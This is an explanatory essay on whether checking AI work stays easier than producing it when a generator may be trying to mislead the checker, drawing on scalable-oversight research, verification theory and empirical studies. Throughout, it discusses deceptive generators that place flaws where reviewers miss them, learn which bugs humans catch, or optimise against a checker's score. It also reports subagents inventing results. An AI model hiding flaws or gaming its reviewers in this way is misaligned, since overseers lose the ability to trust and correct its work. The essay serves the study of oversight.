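# Does Checking AI Work Stay Easy When the AI Is Trying to Mislead the Checker?

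## What does it mean to say that checking AI work is easier than doing it?

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Many plans in the field assume that a person can usually tell whether work is good with less time and skill than it would take to produce it. Researchers shorten this to "evaluation is easier than generation". If the assumption holds, people can keep supervising AI systems that have become better than they are at the work itself, roughly as a manager supervises specialists. Otherwise, human approval gives developers little evidence about whether the work is sound.

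Suppose a software company wants a program to handle its customers' passwords. An AI system writes ten thousand lines in an afternoon, and an engineer has to approve them before the company uses the program. The AI system is the generator and the engineer is the reviewer, which much of the literature calls the "verifier". A reviewer can also be an AI, or a person with an AI's help. The engineer could have written the program herself in several weeks, but reading it, running it and trying to break it takes her two days.

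When people say checking is "easier", they usually mean that it takes less time, as in this case, where it takes days instead of weeks. But a reviewer can still miss the one flaw that lets a stranger into customers' accounts after two days of reading.

### Leike's argument

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, made the premise central to a research plan after relying on it for years. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), on which he was lead author, explicitly assumes that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. According to the paper, this assumption can fail when the AI gives only an answer, but asking for an explanation as well restores it, because an explanation is typically easier to judge than to write.

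Leike made the fuller case in his December 2022 post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. His clearest support comes from computer science. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, while confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP, and the class of problems it can solve quickly P. Most of them believe, though nobody has proved it, that NP is larger, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

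Leike then gives some looser examples. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning and who is playing well. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build one. Employers can judge their staff's work with far less effort than the staff put into it, and if they couldn't, they would promote and dismiss people more or less at random.

Leike gives the most detail on peer review, which comes closest to the task he cares about. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes four people three hours each. Yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, which he considers remarkably high for so little effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree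 on 62.5% of them on average. Committees can also agree because they missed the same flaw.

Leike does not claim that checking is always easier than doing. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Food supplements are a more ordinary exception. Buyers can't test a capsule without a laboratory, and poor products often flood the market. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because buyers can only reward what they can see.

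Leike also wrote that material built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary material, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to generate. For example, an attacker who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a backdoor in the resulting model, meaning a hidden weakness that the attacker can use later. A reviewer who has never heard of the trick will approve the training code. If a program might break out of its test environment, the reviewer has to judge it by reading alone, and Leike conceded that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw.

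Leike wants to apply the premise to alignment research itself. Nobody knows how to align a system far more intelligent than people. He proposes building an AI system about as good at alignment research as human researchers are, having it do the research, and letting people concentrate on judging the results. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 podcast interview, he said that judging such research is much easier than doing it, though still not easy. He thinks the system need not be fully trustworthy, because researchers would mistrust its output anyway and throw away whatever they couldn't rigorously evaluate. He acknowledges that this research would shape the next generation of AI systems, so a system with aims of its own could use it to gain power over people.

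As the work gets harder, reviewers need help, and the premise that checking is easier than doing applies to that help too. Suppose another AI system searches the password program and reports that a particular line fails on a particular input. The engineer can check that one report far more easily than she can comb through ten thousand lines. An AI that points out flaws for a reviewer is called a critic. Using one is a form of scalable oversight, the name for methods that help people supervise tasks they can't easily judge unaided.

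Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk at a workshop of the safety organisation FAR.AI, arranged such assistants in levels. On the first level, people judge the work unaided. On the second, they judge it with the help of an assistant trained only on first-level tasks, and so on for higher levels. He said the weakness is that the assistants soon do work that nobody can check directly, and it becomes hard to know when to trust them.

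Within minutes, the audience was questioning the premise that checking is easier than doing. Answering one interruption, Leike agreed that encryption and handwritten signatures are exceptions, but said what matters is whether the premise fails for the tasks people care about. A listener pointed out that digital signatures fit the premise, since only someone with the secret key can produce one but anyone can verify it. An audience member then raised the hard case of adversarial studies, which test a judge on inputs designed to fool it. Leike called this "exactly the right question" and postponed answering it.

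Near the end he raised a version of it himself. He said an AI system would have an incentive to make alignment proposals that look good to people but contain a fundamental flaw they would struggle to find. He offered no method for telling which proposals people can safely judge, and called this one of the core difficulties. He added that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, the field is in trouble with or without AI, because people with good ideas won't be able to convince anyone else. That reply fits colleagues who argue in good faith, but it leaves open what happens when the proposer chooses ideas for their persuasiveness.

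Leike still holds the view, and has since said more precisely which part is unsolved. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he writes that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that they will also be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. By then Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the company's research code. But he reports little progress, after months of work, on hard tasks that lack a clear standard of success, and he considers supervising work that people no longer understand an open problem.

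### Three kinds of generator

How much the engineer should worry depends on where the flaws in her program come from. Suppose that in every case the flaw is that password reset links never expire, so anyone who finds an old reset email can take over the account.

An honest generator put the flaw there by mistake when it overlooked the expiry rule. The engineer may well miss the flaw, but nothing selected it for being easy to miss.

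An approval-selected generator is a model that developers have trained or filtered on reviewers' approval. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare samples of a model's output and say which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Suppose that reviewers during training reliably rejected programs with no expiry rule in the main file, and often passed programs that had the rule there but switched it off in a separate configuration file. After enough rounds, the model would produce fewer flaws overall, and those that remained would tend to be in configuration files. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the model having any notion of deceiving anyone.

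A deceptive generator deliberately keeps the link from expiring. It puts the fault in the configuration file so that the engineer will skim over it and approve the program.

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike illustrated the trouble with RLHF using two instructions that a model might learn: "Don't write bugs" and "Don't write bugs that humans find". Both fit every judgement that reviewers give, so nobody can tell from the training data which one the model has learned. He also said that a deceptive model could learn from the feedback exactly which bugs people catch and which they miss, and it would need to know this to hide a backdoor. Watching the finished system doesn't settle the matter either, since a helpful model and one pretending to be helpful will behave identically whenever someone is looking.

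Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked what a model learns if reviewers catch its lies nine times in ten and accidentally reward the tenth. Some people expect it to learn a general aversion to lying, while others expect it to learn to lie whenever it can get away with it. Leike answered that nobody knew and that researchers should run the experiments.

### Counting what a reviewer misses

Suppose the engineer reviews 200 programs, and 40 of them contain a serious flaw. She rejects 30 of the flawed programs and accepts 10, so her miss rate, the share of flawed outputs that she accepts, is 25%. (Papers often call this the false positive rate, with acceptance as the "positive" verdict.) Her overall accuracy can be high even with this miss rate. If she also accepts 150 of the 160 sound programs, she judges 180 of the 200 programs correctly, or 90%.

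In 36 of the programs the flaw was in the main code, and she missed 6 of these. In the other 4 it was in a configuration file, and she missed all 4. Her 25% miss rate is an average-case figure, measured over the flaws that ordinarily occur. Her worst case is the kind of flaw she is least able to catch, which here is a flaw in a configuration file, and she misses every one. With only four examples in a year, she might never notice the pattern.

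Her 25% miss rate is a fair forecast for next year as long as the generator is honest and its habits stay the same. If generators are selected for approval, their errors drift towards the configuration files. A deceptive generator that has learned her reading habits puts its errors there every time, so her miss rate against it approaches 100%, even though she is as good at her job as before.

With real AI work, nobody has a list of which outputs are flawed, so Leike recommended in his FAR.AI talk that researchers plant flaws. They take a real answer, make it worse in a known way, show the reviewer either the original or the altered version at random, and count how often the reviewer finds the problem. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported results for AI critics in a similar form, as the probability of missing a bug.

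Such a figure describes only the kind of flaw the researchers planted. In the 2024 talk, Leike warned that the choice of planted flaws matters a lot and that natural-looking ones are hard to make. As a next step, he proposed training models to produce flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible, which would move the measurement from the average case towards the worst case.

Leike and others who share his plan think that people, with help from AI critics, can judge an AI's alignment research more easily than they could do it themselves, and well enough to steer the systems that produce it. Opponents, including a commenter on Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, argue that any process that rewards work for looking good to reviewers also rewards work that fools them. Some add that work that fools reviewers is the only case that matters for safety.

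## Why does it matter whether errors are accidental or chosen?

If the generator had put half of its flaws in configuration files, rather than one in ten, the engineer would have missed 58% of all its flaws instead of 25%, even though she read just as carefully.

To put this in general form, sort all possible flaws into kinds, numbered 1 to n. Let f₁ be the share of flaws that belong to kind 1, let m₁ be the probability that the reviewer accepts an output with that kind of flaw, and so on for the other kinds. Then:

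average miss rate = f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + … + fₙmₙ

worst-case miss rate = the largest of m₁, m₂, …, mₙ

The m's depend on the reviewer and the f's on the generator, so a miss rate measured on one generator's mistakes applies to another generator only if the f's stay roughly the same. The worst case doesn't depend on the f's, so it holds for any generator. It does depend on how finely one sorts the flaws, because some configuration-file flaws are harder to spot than others, and an adversary would pick the harder ones.

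### A worked example

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, and 100 of them contain a flaw. The flaws come in 100 equally common kinds. The reviewer never rejects good work. She catches 95 of the kinds with probability 0.95 and the other five, her weak kinds, with probability 0.10.

If the flaws are accidental, she can expect one of each kind. She misses 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 flaws of the kinds she is good at catching and 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 of the kinds she is weak on, for a total of 9.25 out of 100. She accepts about 909 outputs, of which about 1% are flawed, a rate most companies would be happy with.

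If the generator instead chooses all 100 flaws from the five kinds the reviewer is weak at catching, the same reviewer misses 90 of them, and one in eleven of the outputs she accepts is flawed.

Her average miss rate is also a poor guide to improving her checking. If she learned to catch every flaw of the 95 easier kinds, the average would fall from 9.25% to 4.5%, but her worst-case miss rate would still be 90%.

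But a deceptive generator has an advantage only if it knows something about which kinds of error she usually misses. If it picks a kind at random, its errors get past her 9.25% of the time, the same as an honest generator's. If it picks from a list of 20 kinds that includes all five she usually misses, it succeeds 26% of the time. Leike worries that a model could learn from training feedback what reviewers catch, which could raise its success rate from 9.25% toward 90%.

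Suppose a developer trains a second model to reproduce the mix of outputs that a reviewer accepted from the first, then trains a third on what she accepted from the second. Flaws per thousand outputs fall from 100 to about 10 and then to about 5. Her miss rate on those flaws rises from 9% to 46% and then to 85%, because the flaws she can spot disappear first. The number of flaws she misses per thousand outputs still falls, from about nine with the first model to about four with the third. That is an improvement if the surviving flaws are no worse than the others, but her review now provides almost no evidence about any particular flaw that remains. Real training is messier than this, but the example shows why both camps can point to the same process.

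### Trying more than once

Even a reviewer with a 10% catch rate will probably catch at least one flaw if the generator hides enough of them. Suppose a generator hides flaws of the kind she is weak at catching in 22 outputs, and she has an independent 10% chance of catching each one. The chance that she misses all of them is 0.9²², or just under 10%, so she has about a 90% chance of catching at least one.

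The value of a 10% catch rate depends on how much damage each missed flaw does. On average, nine flaws get past the checker before her first catch. That may be enough if developers can repair nine bad programs and would withdraw the generator after one proven deception. But if a single accepted flaw compromises every customer's account, the generator has a 90% chance of doing that damage on its first attempt.

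Developers could also put 22 reviewers on one output, but the arithmetic is the same only if the reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose instead that all the reviewers can see the same one in ten weak-kind flaws and none of them can see the rest. Each reviewer still catches 10% of these flaws, but 22 reviewers catch no more than one would.

AI judges seem to fall somewhere in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers it examined on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Nobody had designed these mistakes to mislead. Asking another judge about such an answer mostly repeats the error, and adding judges to a majority vote can make acceptance less reliable.

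The voting rule also matters when the reviewers are people. A majority vote among reviewers who each catch 10% would almost never reject anything. The 90% figure assumes that a single objection is enough to reject an output, but real reviewers, unlike the one in the example, also object to good work. If each of the 22 wrongly objected to 5% of sound outputs, independently of the others, together they would reject 68% of them.

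### Problems with a certificate

For some problems, such as Leike's factoring example, a reviewer doesn't need to care how the generator chose its errors. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an extreme version with two 1,000-digit primes, which are practically impossible to recover from their product but take a split second to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei adds sudoku, where anyone can check a finished grid.

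For some problems, such as factoring a number, the solution is its own certificate, meaning a short piece of evidence that lets the reviewer confirm the answer by a fixed procedure. The reviewer multiplies the proposed factors, and a wrong pair will fail this check whether the AI made a mistake or chose the error to mislead.

Computer scientists call this property soundness. A check is sound if, for every false claim and any evidence offered for it, the probability of acceptance is below some small number. In the formula, soundness caps the largest m, so it caps the average too. With a sound check, checking stays easy whatever the generator does, because the definition covers every generator. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, similarly distinguish a guarantee that holds for each false claim, whatever the AI does, from an error rate averaged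 over a collection of tasks.

A sound check can involve chance, as long as the reviewer makes the random choice. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser whose AI system has drawn up a conference schedule that it claims has no clashes. Before any discussion, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. She then picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If the list has ten items and the schedule has a clash, she has at least a 10% chance of catching it, however cleverly the AI answers her questions. After 22 such draws, she has at least a 90% chance of having caught it. The arithmetic is the same as for the repeated checks discussed earlier, but the generator can no longer stop the checks from being independent.

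With only ten requirements, she would do better to check all ten. Random checks save work when one false claim breaks many requirements at once, because a single draw then has a good chance of hitting a broken one. Some mathematical proof formats have this feature. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes checks that read only a random part of a proof and accept a false claim less than half the time. Running such a check 22 times cuts the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in four million.

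People also misread things. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, an organiser who carries out only 80% of her checks correctly is guaranteed an 8% chance of catching an error per draw instead of 10%. This weaker guarantee holds only if she stays that reliable whatever the AI shows her, which is a strong assumption when the AI is trying to confuse her.

### Wentworth's halting programs

Leike took his formal support from NP, where every solution comes with a certificate. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, based an objection on this in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the belief that P differs from NP supports only the much weaker claim that, among problems where checking is easy, checking is easier than doing.

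His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints a word and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine whether every program halts, so there is no general way to verify answers to this task.

One commenter replied that this compares unlike things, because the generator has to produce one program while the verifier has to handle all of them. Most programs that people write to halt are easy to recognise as halting, and a reviewer can send back any program she can't judge and ask for a plainer one. Another commenter said that the generator in Wentworth's story had failed to support its claim, and that a reviewer should demand a proof along with the program and reject any pair that is too hard to check.

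A second example from the comments shows how much a reviewer can gain from that demand. A semiprime is the product of two primes. It is easy to make a large one by multiplying two large primes, but confirming that a given number is a semiprime can require factoring it, which is very hard. If the reviewer insists on seeing the two primes, which the generator already has, she needs only one multiplication and a quick test that each is prime.

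A commenter on the other side argued that verification is hard in the halting example because there is an adversary, possibly an implicit one. The reviewer needs a procedure that works for every possible program when someone may be searching for one on which it fails, but not when programs come only from people trying to be clear. Sending back doubtful programs doesn't help much against such an adversary, who is looking for a program that won't seem doubtful to her.

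This seems logically right to me, and the worked example shows the size of the problem. The reviewer accepts 90% of the kind of flaw she is weak at spotting because she believes she has checked the work and found it sound, so a rule of rejecting whatever she can't verify doesn't catch these flaws.

The rule protects her fully only when verifying an answer means putting it through a check that no wrong answer can pass, as with the two primes, which is the same as the earlier case with a certificate.

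The defenders also answered that if a program looks safe and isn't, someone else can point out the trick, and the reviewer will then see that it was never obviously safe. A flaw has a short certificate, such as an input that makes the program fail, but there is usually no short certificate that a program has no flaws. One commenter said that showing somebody a plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that it contains no hidden message, even when it contains none. Another noted that a company can keep fixing the flaws that an AI reports without ever gaining a reason to believe that none are left. Whether this matters in practice depends on how often a searcher finds the flaws that are there, and no theorem about halting can settle that.

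### What it costs to reject the doubtful

A stricter reviewer also rejects more sound programs. Suppose the five weak kinds all occur in configuration files, 270 of the 900 sound programs have such a file, and the reviewer rejects every program that has one. If errors are accidental, she rejects 270 sound programs to stop 4.5 extra flaws, or 60 programs per flaw. If a generator puts all 100 flaws in configuration files, she stops 90 extra flaws by rejecting the same 270 programs, or three per flaw. The policy may therefore be worthwhile against a deceptive generator even though it looks absurd against an honest one, and she has to decide whether to adopt it without knowing which she faces.

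In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study AI checkers that learn to judge reasoning step by step. These checkers face a trade-off between soundness errors (accepting a wrong step) and completeness errors (rejecting a correct one). A checker that is not allowed to make any soundness errors has to reject every step it has any doubt about. In some of the cases they work out, allowing one more soundness error prevents an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors.

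They also point out that a wrongful rejection often does little harm, since the system can have the generator try again. That holds only when the valuable part of the work can be done in a plainer way. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, list this "legibility tax" among the limits of formal checking, since a format that allows checking may exclude valid ideas that nobody can yet formalise. Much current alignment research is probably like that.

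Asking again creates a second problem, even with an honest generator. Suppose a task is so hard that the generator gets it right 1% of the time, and the reviewer, who still misses 9.25% of wrong answers, sends back everything she rejects until something passes. In 10,000 attempts, she would accept all 100 correct answers and about 916 wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in ten would be right. If the generator were right 90% of the time, 99% of the answers she accepted would be right.

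Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluded that an imperfect check limits accuracy however much computing is used, because drawing more samples doesn't change the probability that a wrong one passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where the more attempts a model needed before an automatic check accepted one, the larger the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This is a reason to trust an answer less when it was accepted only after many rejections.

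### Choosing the best of many

Developers often generate N outputs, have a reviewer or a model trained to predict her verdicts score each one, and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N selection. Because the scores are imperfect, it favors outputs that were scored too high as well as outputs that are good.

How bad this is depends on the errors. In the simplest model, quality and score both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), measured in standard deviations from their averages, and together they are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that the expected quality of the selected output is then

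expected quality = ρ × (expected highest score among N)

The result follows because, under these assumptions, each output's quality equals ρ times its score plus a leftover part that is independent of the score and averages zero. Choosing the output with the highest score doesn't change that average, so the chosen output's expected quality is ρ times its score.

With 100 outputs, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ is 0.5, the winner's true quality is on average about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is half what its score suggests but still much better than a random output. With 1,000 outputs, the gain rises to about 1.6. In this model, choosing from more outputs never lowers the winner's expected quality as long as ρ is above zero, but a score with ρ = 0.5 needs nearly 600 outputs to match what a perfect score would get from 10.

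So the model gives a mild version of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The measure's results are exaggerated but still in the right direction.

Selecting outputs for high scores can fail to improve quality when very large errors are more common than in a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error that is independent of quality, and considers only outputs that score above some threshold. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare enough, raising the threshold keeps raising expected quality for as long as better outputs exist. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors occur occasionally, and huge quality is much rarer, raising the threshold far enough brings expected quality back down to that of an unselected output, because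 an extreme score then almost always comes from a huge error. Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models, which predict human ratings, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also warned that error and quality don't seem to be independent in practice.

A generator that targets the score breaks the Gaussian argument in a more basic way. The argument requires that the N outputs come from a fixed source, on which someone could have measured ρ, and that they differ in score only by luck. This generator instead changes its output in whatever way raises the score most easily. If hiding a flaw is easier than removing it, the part of quality that the score doesn't predict averages below zero among high-scoring outputs, and the ρ that developers measured on ordinary outputs no longer applies. Quality can then fall below that of a random output, which the Gaussian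 model rules out for any positive ρ.

Selecting among solutions can yield a misleading one even when nobody targets the score. Reddy M and Karmakar had a small Claude model write 32 honest solutions to each of a set of programming problems, and had an AI judge score the code without running it. They then picked the solution to each problem that the judge overrated most. The judge overrated these by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they told a model to write subtly wrong code, most of what it wrote was correct, and the judge underrated it. The comparison overstates how well selection works, because they used the true results to find the most overrated solutions, which a developer relying on the judge couldn't do. But it does show that honest samples include solutions that could be used to deceive the judge.

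They also tested a search that directly optimized the checker's score, though only on toy programs. The search began with a short arithmetic program, tried 16 small changes at a time and kept whichever scored highest. Against a learned checker that looked only at surface features, it reached the maximum score within about 15 steps and stayed there, but its programs gave the right output on only about 18% of the test inputs. When the checker ran the programs instead, the same search produced programs that were right on 87% of the inputs.

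## How well do people check AI work when nothing is trying to fool them?

A reviewer's worst-case miss rate can't be lower than her average one, so her record on honest mistakes is the best she will get. That record depends heavily on what she can check the work against.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write out definitions, a theorem and its proof in full detail. A computer then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. An author can make Lean skip a step by writing "sorry", or can add axioms, but a reviewer can search for both. If a proof contains neither and Lean accepts it, the theorem is true as written, barring a bug in Lean. The check is sound, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why.

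But Lean can't check whether the theorem as written is the one people wanted. Suppose a mathematician asks an AI whether a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, which it doesn't. If the AI leaves out the word "positive" when it translates the question into Lean, Lean will accept a one-line proof that a solution exists, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Someone has to catch the error by reading the formal statement carefully, though that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

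On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

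OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, which make up more than half of the total.

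Checking those by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant and only one with a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The number of errors found so far is therefore only a lower limit. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would show how often the model succeeds, which affects how far reviewers should trust its results.

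Even when Lean accepts a translated proof, the original may be wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, using the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof it supplies is wrong because it factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When given this proof to translate into Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took that as confirmation of the original proof would have been wrong, even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

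They found the same kind of mismatch in the proof that OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A lemma in the written paper bounds a certain number of derivatives of one function using four additional derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

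Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The main theorem is therefore probably correct, but anyone who wants to build on a lemma from the paper still has to check that lemma by hand.

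Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than Turing's halting problem. The reply to Wentworth's halting example also applies here, because a reviewer can send back an ambiguous text and ask for a clearer one.

None of these reports suggests that OpenAI's model was hiding errors. But the translation step gives an AI some incentive to be dishonest, because if success means that the code compiles, the AI can succeed by changing the argument without saying so.

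### Code that a company ships

Most software has no formal statement to check it against, so companies rely on tests, on colleagues reading the code, and on whether anything breaks afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these checks at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year, as measured by pull requests. These are proposed changes to the code that colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the product.

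The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas one would expect them to rise if the new code were much worse. The share of pull requests that the company merged went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

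He and colleagues take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other drawbacks. The figures are weak evidence that the code is correct, because a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. Password reset links that never expire work for every honest customer, so that flaw could stay in the product for years without causing a revert. Users may often miss the same flaws that reviewers do.

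The revert share has other problems. Some of a month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when developers made fewer changes, so rapid growth lowers the share even if the code is no better. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He et al. estimate that AI use raised bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6-fold by April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. They had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Safer changes may also be more likely to be labelled as AI-authored.

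Over the same period, the number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share reviewed by AI bots rose from about 19% to about 84%. A steady merge rate is therefore weak evidence that code quality held up, because more lenient review could pass worse code at the same rate.

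Nobody had asked the coding tools to hide anything. The developers had some reason to want quick approvals, since the company counted merged pull requests. The models behind such tools are also usually trained partly on people's ratings, and this study can't show whether that training made their remaining errors harder to spot.

### Experts who know the question

Often no test can settle whether a research paper is good, so people have to judge it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set up unusually good conditions for this kind of review in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and further credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the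 results as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a six-point scale. The second question was how to detect that data has shifted away from what a model was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed there. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found its experiments bizarre and thought the results came from choices made after the fact.

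The experts caught both bad papers, but a reviewer who misses half of all bad papers would also catch both a quarter of the time. The reviewers may also have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers or because they preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits and have released the expert reviews so that others can judge.

They also had AI reviewers assess the agents' drafts. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the experts. But every draft it saw was bad, so nobody can tell whether it was recognising poor work or would have rejected any draft.

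The study does little to support the premise that checking is easier than doing, because these reviewers, unlike ordinary conference reviewers, had already done the work. Leike was impressed that NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

The agents had something to gain by hiding errors, since they knew the review form and had been told to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases, a subagent (a helper given work by the main agent) invented or misreported a result, and the main agent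 caught it each time.

### People who know less than the AI

If AI systems become better than people at the work, reviewers will often lack this kind of expertise. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed studying the problem by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model grade the answers. Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version in 2022, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and existing answer keys stood in for the experts. They did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the chatbot alone. Nobody had told the chatbot to mislead them. In some later experiments with a similar setup, researchers told an AI to argue for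 a wrong answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on how people use AI advice, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included spotting skin cancer, deepfake videos and false headlines. Some participants were medical specialists and many were laypeople. On average, the AI was right in 77% of cases.

When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI.

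The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases. In 13% of all cases, the AI was wrong but the person's first answer was right, so both were wrong in about 10%. If people stick with an answer that the AI agrees with, they end up wrong in all of that 10%, plus a fifth of the 13%. By this estimate, they accept roughly half of the AI's wrong answers, even though the AI isn't trying to persuade them.

Berger and colleagues propose having people judge without seeing the AI's answer. One person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues simulated this by combining the AI's answers with ones that people had given unaided. The method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. The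 drawback is that a second person is needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

This procedure works better because the AI is usually right. Independent judgement beat advice by 10.4 points when the AI was right, but did worse by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person chose the AI's answer 53% of the time without having seen it, which suggests that cases that confuse the AI tend to confuse people too. If the gain and the loss stayed the same, the advantage would disappear if the AI were right in only about 53% of cases.

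The AI advisers, such as a statistical model that predicts whether an offender will be rearrested, were not designed to hide their errors. But some of the material that people judged was made to deceive, including the deepfakes and a set of fake hotel reviews written by paid workers. People without AI help judged the hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. That is why those reviews were the only material on which a second person's independent judgement did clearly worse than AI advice with an explanation.

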